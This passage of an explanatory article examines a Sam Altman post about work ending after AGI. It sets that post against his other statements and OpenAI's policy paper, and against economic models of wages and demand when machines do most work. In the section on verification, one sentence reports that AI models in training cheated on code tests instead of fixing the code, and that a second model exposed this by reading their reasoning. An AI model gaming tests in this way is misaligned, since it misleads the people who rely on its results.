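OpenAI expected serious disruption but did not estimate how much. In a passage quoted by Cyber Daily, the company listed "jobs and entire industries being disrupted" among the risks, but said it strongly believed the benefits would far outweigh the risks. It expected AI to become capable of projects that now take people months, according to a copy of a BBC report on bbctodays.pages.dev, *OpenAI encourages firms to trial four-day weeks to adapt to AI era*. It also admitted that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

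The paper's historical comparison suggests the same view of the future. In a long passage that *Will AI Take My Job?* (Losey, 2026) reproduces, OpenAI compared the coming change with industrialisation in the United States, which caused hardship until governments introduced labour protections, safety standards and a social safety net. Work changed enormously in that period but did not end. The company's hopes for care work and education likewise depend on people still wanting other people to do some jobs.

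OpenAI's proposals are designed for an economy that is growing richer while wages make up less of its income and too few people share in the wealth. A wealth fund can pay citizens only if its investments earn money, and a profit tax raises money only if companies are profitable. If the economy collapsed, as in the first line of the X post, both would bring in very little.

In a later, more specific analysis of the labour market, OpenAI sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by how AI might affect them. It put around 18% of those jobs (27 million) at relatively high risk of automation and 12% in occupations that could grow with AI. OpenAI warned that these shares were not forecasts of how many jobs would disappear. Even if all 27 million disappeared, more than four-fifths of the jobs would remain.

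Critics doubted that OpenAI meant what it proposed. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quoted, called the paper a cynical piece of communication that did not reflect the company's real influence on politics. Other critics pointed out that members of OpenAI's leadership were putting tens of millions of dollars into a political campaign against AI regulation. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the proposals, replied that the scepticism was reasonable and that the company would need to do much more. By 9 June OpenAI had received over 400 responses, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects. OpenAI had promised the grants in April, but they cost far less than the taxes it had suggested.

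### Comparing the blog post with the X post

The X post does not mention the blog post, the attack or the policy paper. The three texts appeared in the same month and share a theme, and some press reports linked the X post to the paper. Nothing on record shows that Altman had either the blog post or the paper in mind when he wrote the two lines.

The blog post and the X post also make very different claims about the economy. In the blog post, Altman wrote that the transition to a better future would be difficult but that governments could ease it. The first line of the X post describes a collapse and does not mention a remedy or anything that follows. The speaker of that line is certain of the collapse, whereas Altman in the blog post called fear justified. The policy paper differs even more from that line, because it discusses trials of a four-day week, which would be pointless to anyone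 who expected all work to end.

These differences count against reading the first line as a sincere forecast. The rest of the blog post undermines that reading, although Altman's admission that fear is justified seemed to support it. If the line was a sincere forecast, he had either become much gloomier in sixteen days or been hiding a darker opinion. Both are possible, since he had written that people must be ready to change their minds quickly, and a chief executive has obvious reasons to sound hopeful in public. The policy paper is also weaker evidence of his own beliefs than the blog post, because his staff wrote it. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, treated the paper's tax proposals as Altman's personal wishes, which a company document cannot establish.

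In his statement of principles of 26 April, Altman called for democratic decisions about AI and for prosperity shared by everyone, ForkLog reported. He was therefore still making the blog post's argument on the day he posted, in quotation marks, a line about economic collapse. It seems unlikely that he had suddenly lost hope.

### Whether the joke undercut the plea for calm

If the X post was a joke about people who predict collapse, it may have supported the plea for calmer language. Ridicule can make a frightening prediction seem less certain, and the post's second line offers a more cheerful picture of a person with too much to do. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer that picture. In a staff memo described in the same issue of Platformer as Newton's column, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of building its story on fear and wrote that OpenAI's "positive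 message will win over time".

The joke also does not break a rule against inflaming people. It blames nobody and gives no one a reason to hate anyone, so it would pass Mowshowitz's test even if Altman had meant the first line literally. If by "rhetoric" Altman meant hostility, he had kept to his own request.

Altman's post was less consistent with what he had written about the power of words and narratives. He had just said that he underestimated how an article could affect people in an anxious time, and then he posted a sentence about economic collapse without indicating whether he believed it. A few more words would have prevented reports that took the sentence literally, though they would have weakened the joke.

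Mockery is also hard to reconcile with his statement that the fear is justified. The claim that *no one* will work is easy to mock because it is so extreme. A bookkeeper who worries about losing a job to software believes something much more modest, and OpenAI itself treated such job losses as a serious risk in the policy paper. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, had acknowledged this worry on the day the paper came out. In the video that Losey transcribed, he imagined workers asking themselves, "is the AI going to replace me?" Workers who have asked that question get no answer from a joke about a programmer who cannot bear to stop working, and they may well feel that the joke is about them.

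## What Altman has said about work before and since

Altman has talked publicly about AI and jobs since at least 2014. He has often predicted that AI will destroy many jobs, and he has said it will probably replace most of the ones people have today. The first line of the X post goes further than anything else he is known to have said on the subject. He has also said that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, may fall, but he expects people to get richer at the same time.

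### Three predictions about jobs

Every big change in technology has ended some jobs, so predicting that AI will do the same is modest. The claim that most present jobs will vanish is much bolder, but even if it came true, everyone could still have work. Two hundred years ago most Americans farmed. Nearly all of those jobs have gone, and the farmers' descendants do other work. For *nobody* to work, as in the first line, people would also have to find nothing new that anyone would pay them for, or no longer need or want to be paid.

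Altman often talks about "things to do" rather than jobs, which makes his position on that last prediction harder to determine. A pensioner can have plenty to do without a job, so when Altman says that people will find new things to do, he isn't necessarily saying that they will be paid.

### From 2014 to the end of 2025

The oldest remark comes closest to the post's first line. In 2014 Altman warned of "a new idle class" and considered universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, as a remedy. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, collects this and several later remarks. Smith thought Altman then broadly shared the popular belief that AI would make most or all people obsolete. Still, an idle class is only part of a society, and a government can pay a basic income only if the economy produces something to fund it.

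In 2021 Altman wrote that the price of "many kinds of labor" would fall towards zero. If software can do an hour of bookkeeping for a few cents, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work, and the bookkeeper has to find work that software cannot do or that customers prefer to get from a human. Altman's phrase "many kinds" allows for such work, so his prediction covers at most the majority of present jobs, though it is frightening for the people whose jobs it covers.

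He sounded milder two years later, when ChatGPT was new and its faults were easy to see. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good at doing tasks'* that Altman thought AI tools were good at tasks but bad at whole jobs, and in the short term were more likely to change a person's job than to take it. In 2024 Altman wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if those things would not look like real jobs to people today. Smith dates Altman's consistent optimism from about this point.

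Altman explained his optimism most fully in *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay on his personal blog. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but also a world growing rich so fast that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He gave two reasons for thinking that people would stay busy. The first was that people found new work and new wants after the industrial revolution. The second was that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care much about machines, which gives human workers an advantage they keep even when machines are more capable.

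Altman also joked in the essay that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern people have "fake jobs" and are only playing games to amuse themselves. He hoped that the jobs of the far future would look just as fake to us, and had no doubt that the people doing them would find them important. When he told a version of the joke elsewhere, he met a backlash for suggesting that many of the office jobs AI was eliminating were "not real work", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. In the essay, though, the farmer is wrong, and Altman's point is that work continues in forms that earlier people would not recognise.

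Altman made harsher remarks in the same years. TIME's reporter quoted several in Schneid (2026), *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*. Altman had said that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today" and that whole categories would be "totally, totally gone". He had also said that the people affected would "find all sorts of new things to do". The headline's "jobs apocalypse" fits the first two remarks but not the third. In December 2025 Altman said that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer".

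### February and March 2026

In early February 2026, Altman wrote on X that he had built an app with Codex. He called it "very fun" until he asked the agent for ideas and a couple were better than his own. "I felt a little useless, and it was sad," he wrote. In a follow-up, he said he was sure people would find "much better and more interesting ways to spend our time", but he was already "nostalgic for the present" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'I felt a little useless, and it was sad'*).

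Many people answered angrily. A recruiter asked him how he thought an average office worker would feel when AI took their job, and a food writer described watching her career disappear. Altman had drawn a similar reaction in March, when he thanked the people who once wrote complex software "character-by-character". Thousands of technology workers were losing their jobs at the time, and Futurism's *Thanks, You're Fired* called the message "twisting the knife". By late April he had good reason to know that readers could react very badly to a wry post about Codex and work.

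Altman's February post shows that he used Codex, enjoyed it and had strong feelings about it, so the sleepless speaker in the second line of the X post could well be a comic version of him. But he wrote the February post in his own voice, without quotation marks, as he had when he denied that OpenAI had built AGI.

On 11 March, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment company BlackRock in Washington, Altman said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital. Returning to his February comparison with the chips that run AI, he said that if it is hard "to outwork a GPU" in many current jobs, "then that changes." An employer who can rent a machine to do the work has less to lose when an employee asks for a rise or leaves. Altman said he had no solution: "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

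He also talked about a "forever deflationary world", meaning one in which prices keep falling, and said that GDP might plummet in it, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. Suppose, for example, that a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract and AI brings the price down to $10. If customers then order twenty times as many contracts, they spend $200 instead of $1,000. They could spend the other $800 on something else, so GDP at current prices falls only if this happens across much of the economy. Real GDP, which leaves out price changes, could rise at the same time.

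The BlackRock remarks are the best evidence in the record that the post's first line was sincere. A careless listener could summarise Altman's comments that GDP might plummet and that workers were losing their bargaining power as a prediction that the economy would collapse. Lichtenberg noted that the remarks resembled a Citrini Research essay, widely read that winter, about deflation that spirals into chaos within 18 months. Altman, however, was describing a shift from managing scarcity to managing "abundance". He expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, and he predicted that company heads would become unable to do their jobs without AI, which implies that they would still have jobs.

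### The statement of principles of 26 April

OpenAI published *Our principles*, a statement of its principles signed by Altman alone, on the same day as the X post (Altman, 2026). In it, he imagined a world in which most people "could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today". He believed that people would "find new ways to generate value" if everyone had cheap AI. He added that governments might need "new economic models" so that everybody could take part in creating that value. The statement does not contain the words "jobs", "wages" or "unemployment".

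Two sentences in it are very hard to reconcile with the certainty of collapse in the first line. Altman wrote, "Like the present, the future won't be all bad or all good," and later called the future "very unpredictable" and promised to change OpenAI's positions as the company learned more.

A statement of company principles is a kind of advertisement, and lawyers and communications staff may have helped with it, so it is weak evidence of what Altman fears in private. He did include an unwelcome possibility, that a handful of companies would control superintelligence and hold most of the power. This was his worst case, and he did not mention an economic collapse.

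### "Jobs doomerism"

Around 1 May 2026, Altman directly attacked gloomy predictions about work in another post on X. He had posted it by 3 May, when the Indian site LatestLY published *Sam Altman Says AI Will Elevate Not Replace Humans*. In an article published on 5 May, Smith dated Altman's post to "the other day". The post and the two quoted lines are at most a week apart.

Neowin quoted the post's main phrases. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them". He called "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong", because people would find new and more fulfilling work. Those who did not want to work hard would not have to, and could still have an "amazing life of prosperity". LatestLY instead put the words "overly pessimistic" in quotation marks, which looks like a paraphrase of "doomerism" and drops the qualifications "likely" and "long-term".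 With those words, Altman left open that the doomers may be right, and that there could be several bad years first even if they are wrong in the long term.

The statement about replacing people is about OpenAI's aim, and a company that hopes to help office workers can still sell a product that their employers use to dismiss them. Altman's forecast is in the other half of the post, where he answered the first line almost point by point. He said that some people might choose to work little, others would do new work, and the economy would be rich enough to support both. He did not mention the X post of 26 April or explain where people who stopped working would get their income.

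### "Delighted to be wrong"

On 26 May, exactly a month after the X post, Altman appeared by video at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs "by now". "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he told the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, as quoted in the Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", which he said some other AI companies were promoting or discussing.

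Altman admitted he was wrong about how quickly one group of jobs would disappear. He did not retract a prediction that nobody would work, and no reporter quoted him making one.

Altman changed his view after letting an AI answer his messages under the label "this is Sam's AI". The experience convinced him that people care about dealing with a person, as TechRadar reported in *I'm delighted to be wrong*. He went back to answering some of the messages himself. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions*, he could not imagine handing this large part of his day to an AI "anytime soon". His example does not carry over well to other people, because a chief executive can decide for himself which messages to answer, while a call centre worker's employer makes that decision and considers the cost.

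He gave a different reason in remarks about businesses that use Codex. He thought he had "underestimated how jagged these models are going to be", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. By "jagged" he meant that models do some things brilliantly and others, such as supervising long, complex tasks, badly. This is a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs for now. It doesn't apply to the post's first line, which is about the period after AGI, because a system that outperforms people at most valuable work would no longer have most of those weaknesses. The argument about human contact could still hold then.

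### From July to December

Altman discussed the more distant future in an episode of Ti Morse's podcast *Relentless* released on 26 July, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He said people would be busier than expected after superintelligence. This contradicts the post's first line more directly than anything else he has said, since it is about a world with even stronger AI. He said technology had never delivered the promised four-hour working week, "And I don't expect AI to change that."

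He argued that people's wants grow as fast as their means to satisfy them, and that people compare themselves with one another. "It's like a relative game," he said in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026). If AI doubled what everybody could produce, nobody would move ahead of anyone else, so people who care about rank would have as much reason to work as before. He also thought that people want to create things and feel useful. TechSpot objected that he seemed to assume everyone has a satisfying career, and that people in monotonous jobs would gladly work fewer hours for the same pay. That objection is fair, but it concerns what people would like. Altman's prediction would fail in a more basic way if people wanted to compete but machines could do everything they had to offer for less money.

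In August he told the podcaster David Senra that the economy "just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" (TechSpot, *We've all been too ambitious*, 2026). He complained that the AI industry had made people more afraid by warning of mass job losses, and said that promises of a basic income or an end to compulsory work miss what many people value most, such as autonomy and a say in their own future. He criticized what he called an "anti-human" sales pitch, in which a few companies would control AI and hand out safety and abundance in return.

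The last of these interviews appeared on 6 December on the podcast of the investment firm a16z. Altman said that AI is "massively deflationary, so society is going to get way richer", and that "GDP may go down" while the quality of life goes up a lot, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This repeats the BlackRock idea from nine months earlier in a more cheerful tone. He would not make a confident prediction about 2029. In the Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said that people in 2000 could foresee 2020 fairly well and people in 2020 could roughly foresee 2025, but that he could no longer see three years ahead.

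He still had concerns about the technology. In the same conversation he called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself and how far it may surpass people. According to another Chinese version, APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he granted that retraining workers is always hard, though he thought AI was easier to learn than any earlier technology. He expected the change to feel more like the Renaissance than the industrial revolution, when people gained material comfort but lost some of their humanity in factory shifts. He said the AI industry had in effect offered people the life of a contented pet, with plenty to eat and no control over their future. He thought this was both the wrong goal and bad publicity.

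### A steady view or a change of message

Smith considered both explanations of this record in his article of 5 May. He called the shift "more evolution than revolution" in Altman's case, because Altman had been saying since 2024 that new tasks would replace the old ones. He also pointed out that Altman had never been as gloomy about jobs as some of his colleagues.

But he could "feel the winds shifting" across the industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen had begun to attack predictions of mass job loss more loudly, and Altman had called AI executives who made them "tone-deaf". Smith thought the old message had been a terrible sales pitch because it in effect promised that the product would put customers and their descendants on welfare forever and might also kill everyone. Polls showed Americans turning strongly against AI. Politicians of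 both parties had begun to talk about restraining the companies, and some people in politics and the industry were discussing nationalisation. A company seeking friendly terms from the government does better if officials do not see it as a destroyer of jobs.

Smith also offered a theory in circulation that OpenAI was setting itself apart from Anthropic by presenting itself as the firm that wanted to help people rather than replace them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the most vocal in predicting that AI would displace workers, and Smith believed that Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and market value, though he admitted that such figures are hard to compare for private companies. He also noted that OpenAI was talking less about AGI, a term that appears twice in the new principles and 12 times in the 2018 Charter.

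He did not think the new message was empty. He wrote that people in the industry who keep saying AI will help workers might come to believe it, and might then build products that do. But he doubted one of the message's main premises, that customers will always pay for a human touch, because he had seen people pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid talking to a driver.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Schneid that it was hard to say whether companies had "actually changed their forecasts" or were only trying to change the story. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public that spring and aimed to raise its yearly revenue from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030. It had an interest in persuading investors that AI would do an enormous amount of work, but also in reassuring voters that there would still be work for them. Altman told investors in Washington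 in March that it would be hard to outwork a machine, then told a bank's guests in Sydney in May that there would be no jobs apocalypse.

Altman's remarks in August show that he thinks about how forecasts are presented as well as what they predict. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him imitating AI builders who announce that "50% of the jobs are going to go away in the next year" and then hope that everyone will be okay. He complained that this "seems really scary".

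The two explanations fit different parts of the record. His long-term forecast has hardly changed since 2024, and a fall in his popularity in 2026 cannot explain what he wrote two years earlier. His short-term forecast did change, by his own account, and he gave reasons that can be checked against employment figures. His tone changed most. In March he talked about a painful adjustment and said nobody had the answer, and by May he was scolding "doomerism", although his long-term belief was the same. Politics and competition are likely causes of the change in tone.

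Neither explanation supports reading the post's first line as sincere. If Altman's view was steady, he did not believe that nobody would work. If he was trying to calm the public and make Anthropic look like the frightening company, he had good reason to keep such a belief to himself and to make fun of the prediction. If he is privately much gloomier than he sounds, as a cynic might suppose, then his public statements, including the X post, are no guide to what he thinks.

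### Reading the April post through later statements

Altman's remarks from July or December cannot establish what he meant in April, because his views may have changed, as he says they did about office jobs. Reports that he had predicted a collapse may also have influenced what he said next. He attacked "jobs doomerism" a few days after the April post, but he would have had reason to do so whether that post was a joke that misfired or a forecast he regretted. We therefore can't tell from the later post which of the two he was correcting, or whether he was correcting anything.

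Altman said in December 2025 that he was not a long-term doomer, and around 1 May that the doomers were probably wrong in the long term. If the first line of the post were his real opinion, he would have had to abandon this view after December and return to it within a week of the post. That is possible, but nobody has found any other sign of it, and the principles he published on the same Sunday count against it.

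His imitation in August shows that he sometimes states an alarming prediction in the voice of people he disagrees with. On the podcast he told listeners beforehand whom he was imitating, which he had not done on X.

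## Economic models of a world in which machines do the work

The first line of the X post contains two claims, that nobody will work after AGI and that the economy will collapse. Whatever Altman meant by them, one could be true without the other, though the speaker seems to think the end of work would cause the collapse. If everyone stopped working today, the economy would collapse, because people still run the farms, power stations and hospitals. After AGI, machines could run them, so a collapse would need some other cause. Economists who have modelled such a world mostly find that output would grow very fast, but wages might not.

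### A worked example

In a simple example, a hundred people each make one unit of goods a year and earn one unit. Output is 100, and all of it goes to wages. Then machines arrive that do the work of 900 more people, and output rises tenfold to 1,000. If each person still earns one unit, wages still total 100, and the other 900 goes to the owners of the machines. The labour share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers, has fallen from 100% to 10%, although no worker earns less.

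If all hundred people now stopped working, the machines would still make 900 units, nine times what the economy made before. Total output would hardly change, so the end of work would not by itself cause a collapse. But people who owned no machines would have no income, which would be a disaster for them.

Wages may not stay at one unit, however. Suppose production also requires land, the supply of land is fixed, and landowners receive 10% of output as rent. Before the machines arrive, workers earn 0.9 units each and landowners get 10 in total. Afterwards, ten times as much work is done on the same land, so each additional unit of work adds less output than the one before. Under a standard formula, in which output is proportional to the amount of work raised to the power of 0.9, output reaches about 794 instead of 1,000. A worker now earns about 0.71 units, the same as a machine doing the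 same job. Output has risen almost eightfold, but pay has fallen by a fifth. If landowners received half of output instead of a tenth, output would roughly triple and pay would fall by more than two-thirds. A fixed supply of energy would have the same effect.

The cases so far assume that someone buys everything the economy produces. But if the owners in the simpler case held back a third of their 900, neither spending nor investing it, workers would spend 100 and owners 600, leaving spending 300 short of output. This is a demand shortfall, in which people and firms together spend less than the economy can produce. Firms that couldn't sell their goods would cut production to 700, which would reduce incomes and then spending. If workers still received a tenth of income and owners still held back a third of theirs, output would fall to 490, then 343, and by the seventh round it would be below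 the original 100.

The owners could stop the slide by investing the 300, since money spent on building a data centre is income for the builders. Lower interest rates would encourage this, because they make borrowing cheaper for firms and saving less attractive for owners. The government could also tax the owners and give the money to people who would spend it. The public wealth fund OpenAI proposed would have a similar effect.

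Any of these remedies could fail. Firms won't build factories if they don't expect to have customers, no matter how cheap loans are. Central banks can't push interest rates far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. A government may act too late, or the owners may be powerful enough to block the tax. But the economy would collapse only if all of these remedies failed together for a long time.

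### Korinek and Suh on falling wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, studied how wages and output change as machines take over work. They defined AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can, which is stricter than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter. They divided work into very small tasks and ranked them by the computing power a machine needs for each. Walking over rough ground, for example, needs far more than adding up a spreadsheet. As computers improve, machines can do tasks progressively higher up the ranking, and only people can do the rest.

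In this model, automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer of those tasks, which lowers their pay. Wages rise at first because the productivity gain is larger, then fall as the crowding outweighs it. Workers lose their scarcity value completely when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labour, both measured by the work they can do.

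If there is ten times as much capital as labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11, or about 91%, of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then start to plunge at about 83% and lose about 85% of their value. Wages can therefore collapse while people must still do about a tenth of tasks. With equal amounts of capital and labour, this happens when machines can do only half of tasks. AGI as OpenAI defines it could arrive before or after labour stops being scarce, depending on how much capital the economy has built up.

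Korinek and Suh simulated four possible futures.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise about as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | None left after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None left after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
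| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Growing 18% a year, output doubles roughly every four years. A wage "collapse" in these simulations means a worker ends up earning the same as an equivalent amount of capital. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

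The recovery in the last scenario happens because capital accumulates until machines are plentiful, which makes people scarce again in the tasks that still need them. With the same values, and if some tasks always need a person, wages keep rising in the long run as long as the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by less than 18% a year. Faster automation speeds up wage growth until that share is shrinking by about 9% a year, and slows it beyond that rate.

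Korinek and Suh also added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of output. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and the economy eventually stops growing. This is their bleakest result, but the economy is still rich and does not collapse. They also found that wages can continue to rise, even when machines could do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

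The model cannot test either half of the first line because its assumptions rule out both. Everyone offers the same amount of labour at any wage, so nobody stops working. A single typical household owns all the capital and does all the work, so no group is left without income, and firms always sell what they make. Its results are strong grounds for concern about pay but provide little evidence about demand.

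### Restrepo on being missed

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, came to a less gloomy conclusion about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He distinguished "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which people value but growth does not require. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He assumed that AI can do all of this work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing.

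Machines would then take on all the bottleneck work. If people alone produced energy, for instance, a fixed number of workers would limit economic growth even as machines made more of everything else each year. Some supplementary work might remain with people because the computers would be more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo raised it only as an "intriguing possibility".

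In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is A × (Q + H). Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the value of one unit of computing power. A worker's wage is therefore the value of the computing power that would replace them, so cheap computing holds wages down, as Altman predicted in 2021. But an employer has a reason to pay up to the cost of that computing power, because hiring a person frees the computers for other work.

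Under these assumptions, wages stay above zero but stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cited estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion brains at the upper estimate would perform 10^28, a tiny fraction of that.

He also argued that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. In the worked example, the hundred people could move to an island without machines and go on making 100 units, so the machine economy would have to pay them at least that much to stay. But this requires land, and if land is scarce, the owners of the machines can outbid them for it, as happened when pay fell by a fifth. Restrepo accepted this objection but replied that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still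 rise. A worker who owns no land would receive none of the rents, however, and could still be worse off.

If computing power is the main limit on automation, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can eliminate a group of workers' last advantage over machines, and their pay drops at once.

Restrepo ended by writing that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." The speaker of the first line assumes that the economy would still depend on human work in a world where it would not. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, assumed competitive markets that make full use of all workers and machines, so his model, like Korinek and Suh's, leaves out demand shortfalls.

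### Checking the machines and wanting a person

How much work remains for people depends on whether some tasks still need a human once AI is very capable. One candidate is verification, which means finding out whether the result of a task is what somebody wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, separates verification from carrying out the task. AI makes carrying out tasks much cheaper, but verification still takes human attention and working institutions. The paper's name for the distance between the two is the "Measurability Gap".

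On this account, a job is at risk when its results are easy to measure, even if it takes years of training. Work that is hard to check keeps its value. But companies that use AI instead of junior staff also stop training the people who would later do the checking. Skipping the checks saves a company money at once, so it has a reason to skip them even if the errors add up across the economy. If banks or power companies skipped checks on a large scale, they could cause a crisis even with plenty of customers. The first line does not mention this danger, which is a more plausible cause of sudden breakdown than the end of work.

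The paper's own evidence also suggests that people may not do the checking forever. AI models in training learned to cheat on tests of their code instead of fixing the code, and a second AI model exposed the cheating by reading their reasoning. The second model did most of the checking, although a person had to decide what counted as cheating.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects people to keep some work because customers want a person to do it. On the Dwarkesh podcast, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. Therapists, teachers and tailors can all belong to it. In *What will be scarce?*, he gave the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer people and more machines, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store.

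Imas based his forecast on how Americans left farming for other work. People can eat only so much, so as food became cheaper they spent more of their income on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. He expects AI to similarly shift workers from factories and offices into care, education and hospitality. In one of his experiments, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% when AI had been involved.

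In a reply under the essay, a commenter who is evidently the economist Philip Trammell questions the comparison with farming. The commenter argues that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, yet almost none of our spending now goes to performers. This is because inventors kept creating other things to buy, and AI would speed up that invention. On this view, what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy after AGI.

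This objection is strong against the idea that human contact will keep the labour share high, but Imas argued only that the share would not fall to zero. He was less hopeful about poorer countries that make standard goods for rich ones. Even a small relational sector matters for the first line, because "no one" would be wrong if some customers still paid for a human nurse.

### The Citrini scenario and its critics

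The fullest case for a collapse is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 February by the investment research firm CitriniResearch. It takes the form of a memo dated June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. The introduction describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors took it seriously, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of that week's fall in share prices to it.

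In the scenario, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Employers spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more dismissals. Well-paid people who seemed safe borrowers can no longer pay their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because AI lets their customers build the same tools themselves. Output still looks healthy in the statistics, but the money goes to owners of computing power and never reaches ordinary shoppers. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP".

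This scenario adds a financial crisis to the worked example's demand shortfall. The debts make it more believable, because a household that loses its salary can stop paying its mortgage within months, long before AI has taken most jobs. But it supports the first line less than its reputation suggests, because it describes a severe recession on the way to AGI, in which most people are still working. With unemployment at 10.2%, about nine in ten people who want a job still have one, and the US rate peaked at almost the same level after the 2008 financial crisis.

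Two days later Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He reported that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and he mocked the confidence of the forecast, given that economists struggle to predict employment two months ahead. Figures from early 2026 cannot refute a story about 2028, but Citrini had placed the first large layoffs in that winter, so the figures mainly show that its timetable was too fast.

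Flight's economic objections were stronger. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also take vastly more computing power. Growing demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people once the machine cost more than the employee. Restrepo's model has the same limit on automation. This limit slows the spiral but doesn't permanently protect workers if computing keeps getting cheaper.

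Flight also argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves shoppers with more to spend, and that owners reinvest their profits, pay tax on them or spend them. He said Citrini's scenario requires that none of the income from capital be spent. That is too strong, because spending falls short whenever owners hold back more than others are willing to borrow and spend. In the worked example, owners spend or invest two-thirds of their income and the economy still spirals downwards. But Flight was right that Citrini had not explained why so much money would stay idle.

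The economist Tyler Cowen was also among the critics. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong leaned toward the critics' view but reported some support for a milder version of the scenario. During the early industrial revolution, output per person in Britain grew for decades while wages stagnated. The historian Robert Allen named this the "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, and told Armstrong that he thought a similar pause had begun in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. The precedent makes a long period of poor wages more plausible, but it is evidence against a collapse, because the British economy grew throughout.

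### How a shortfall could last

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asked whether a fall in demand could make the economy shrink. The paper begins with an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Once machines do both jobs, the workers have no income. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items, although its machines could produce 10,000.

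He then illustrated the idea with a model in which output equals B/(1 − m), where B is baseline spending, which does not depend on current income, and m is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Before AGI, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of any extra, while owners receive the rest and spend 20% of any extra. That makes m 0.62, and with B at 38, output is 100. After AGI, workers receive 5% of income, so m falls to 0.235. Prices drop by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Output falls to 52.

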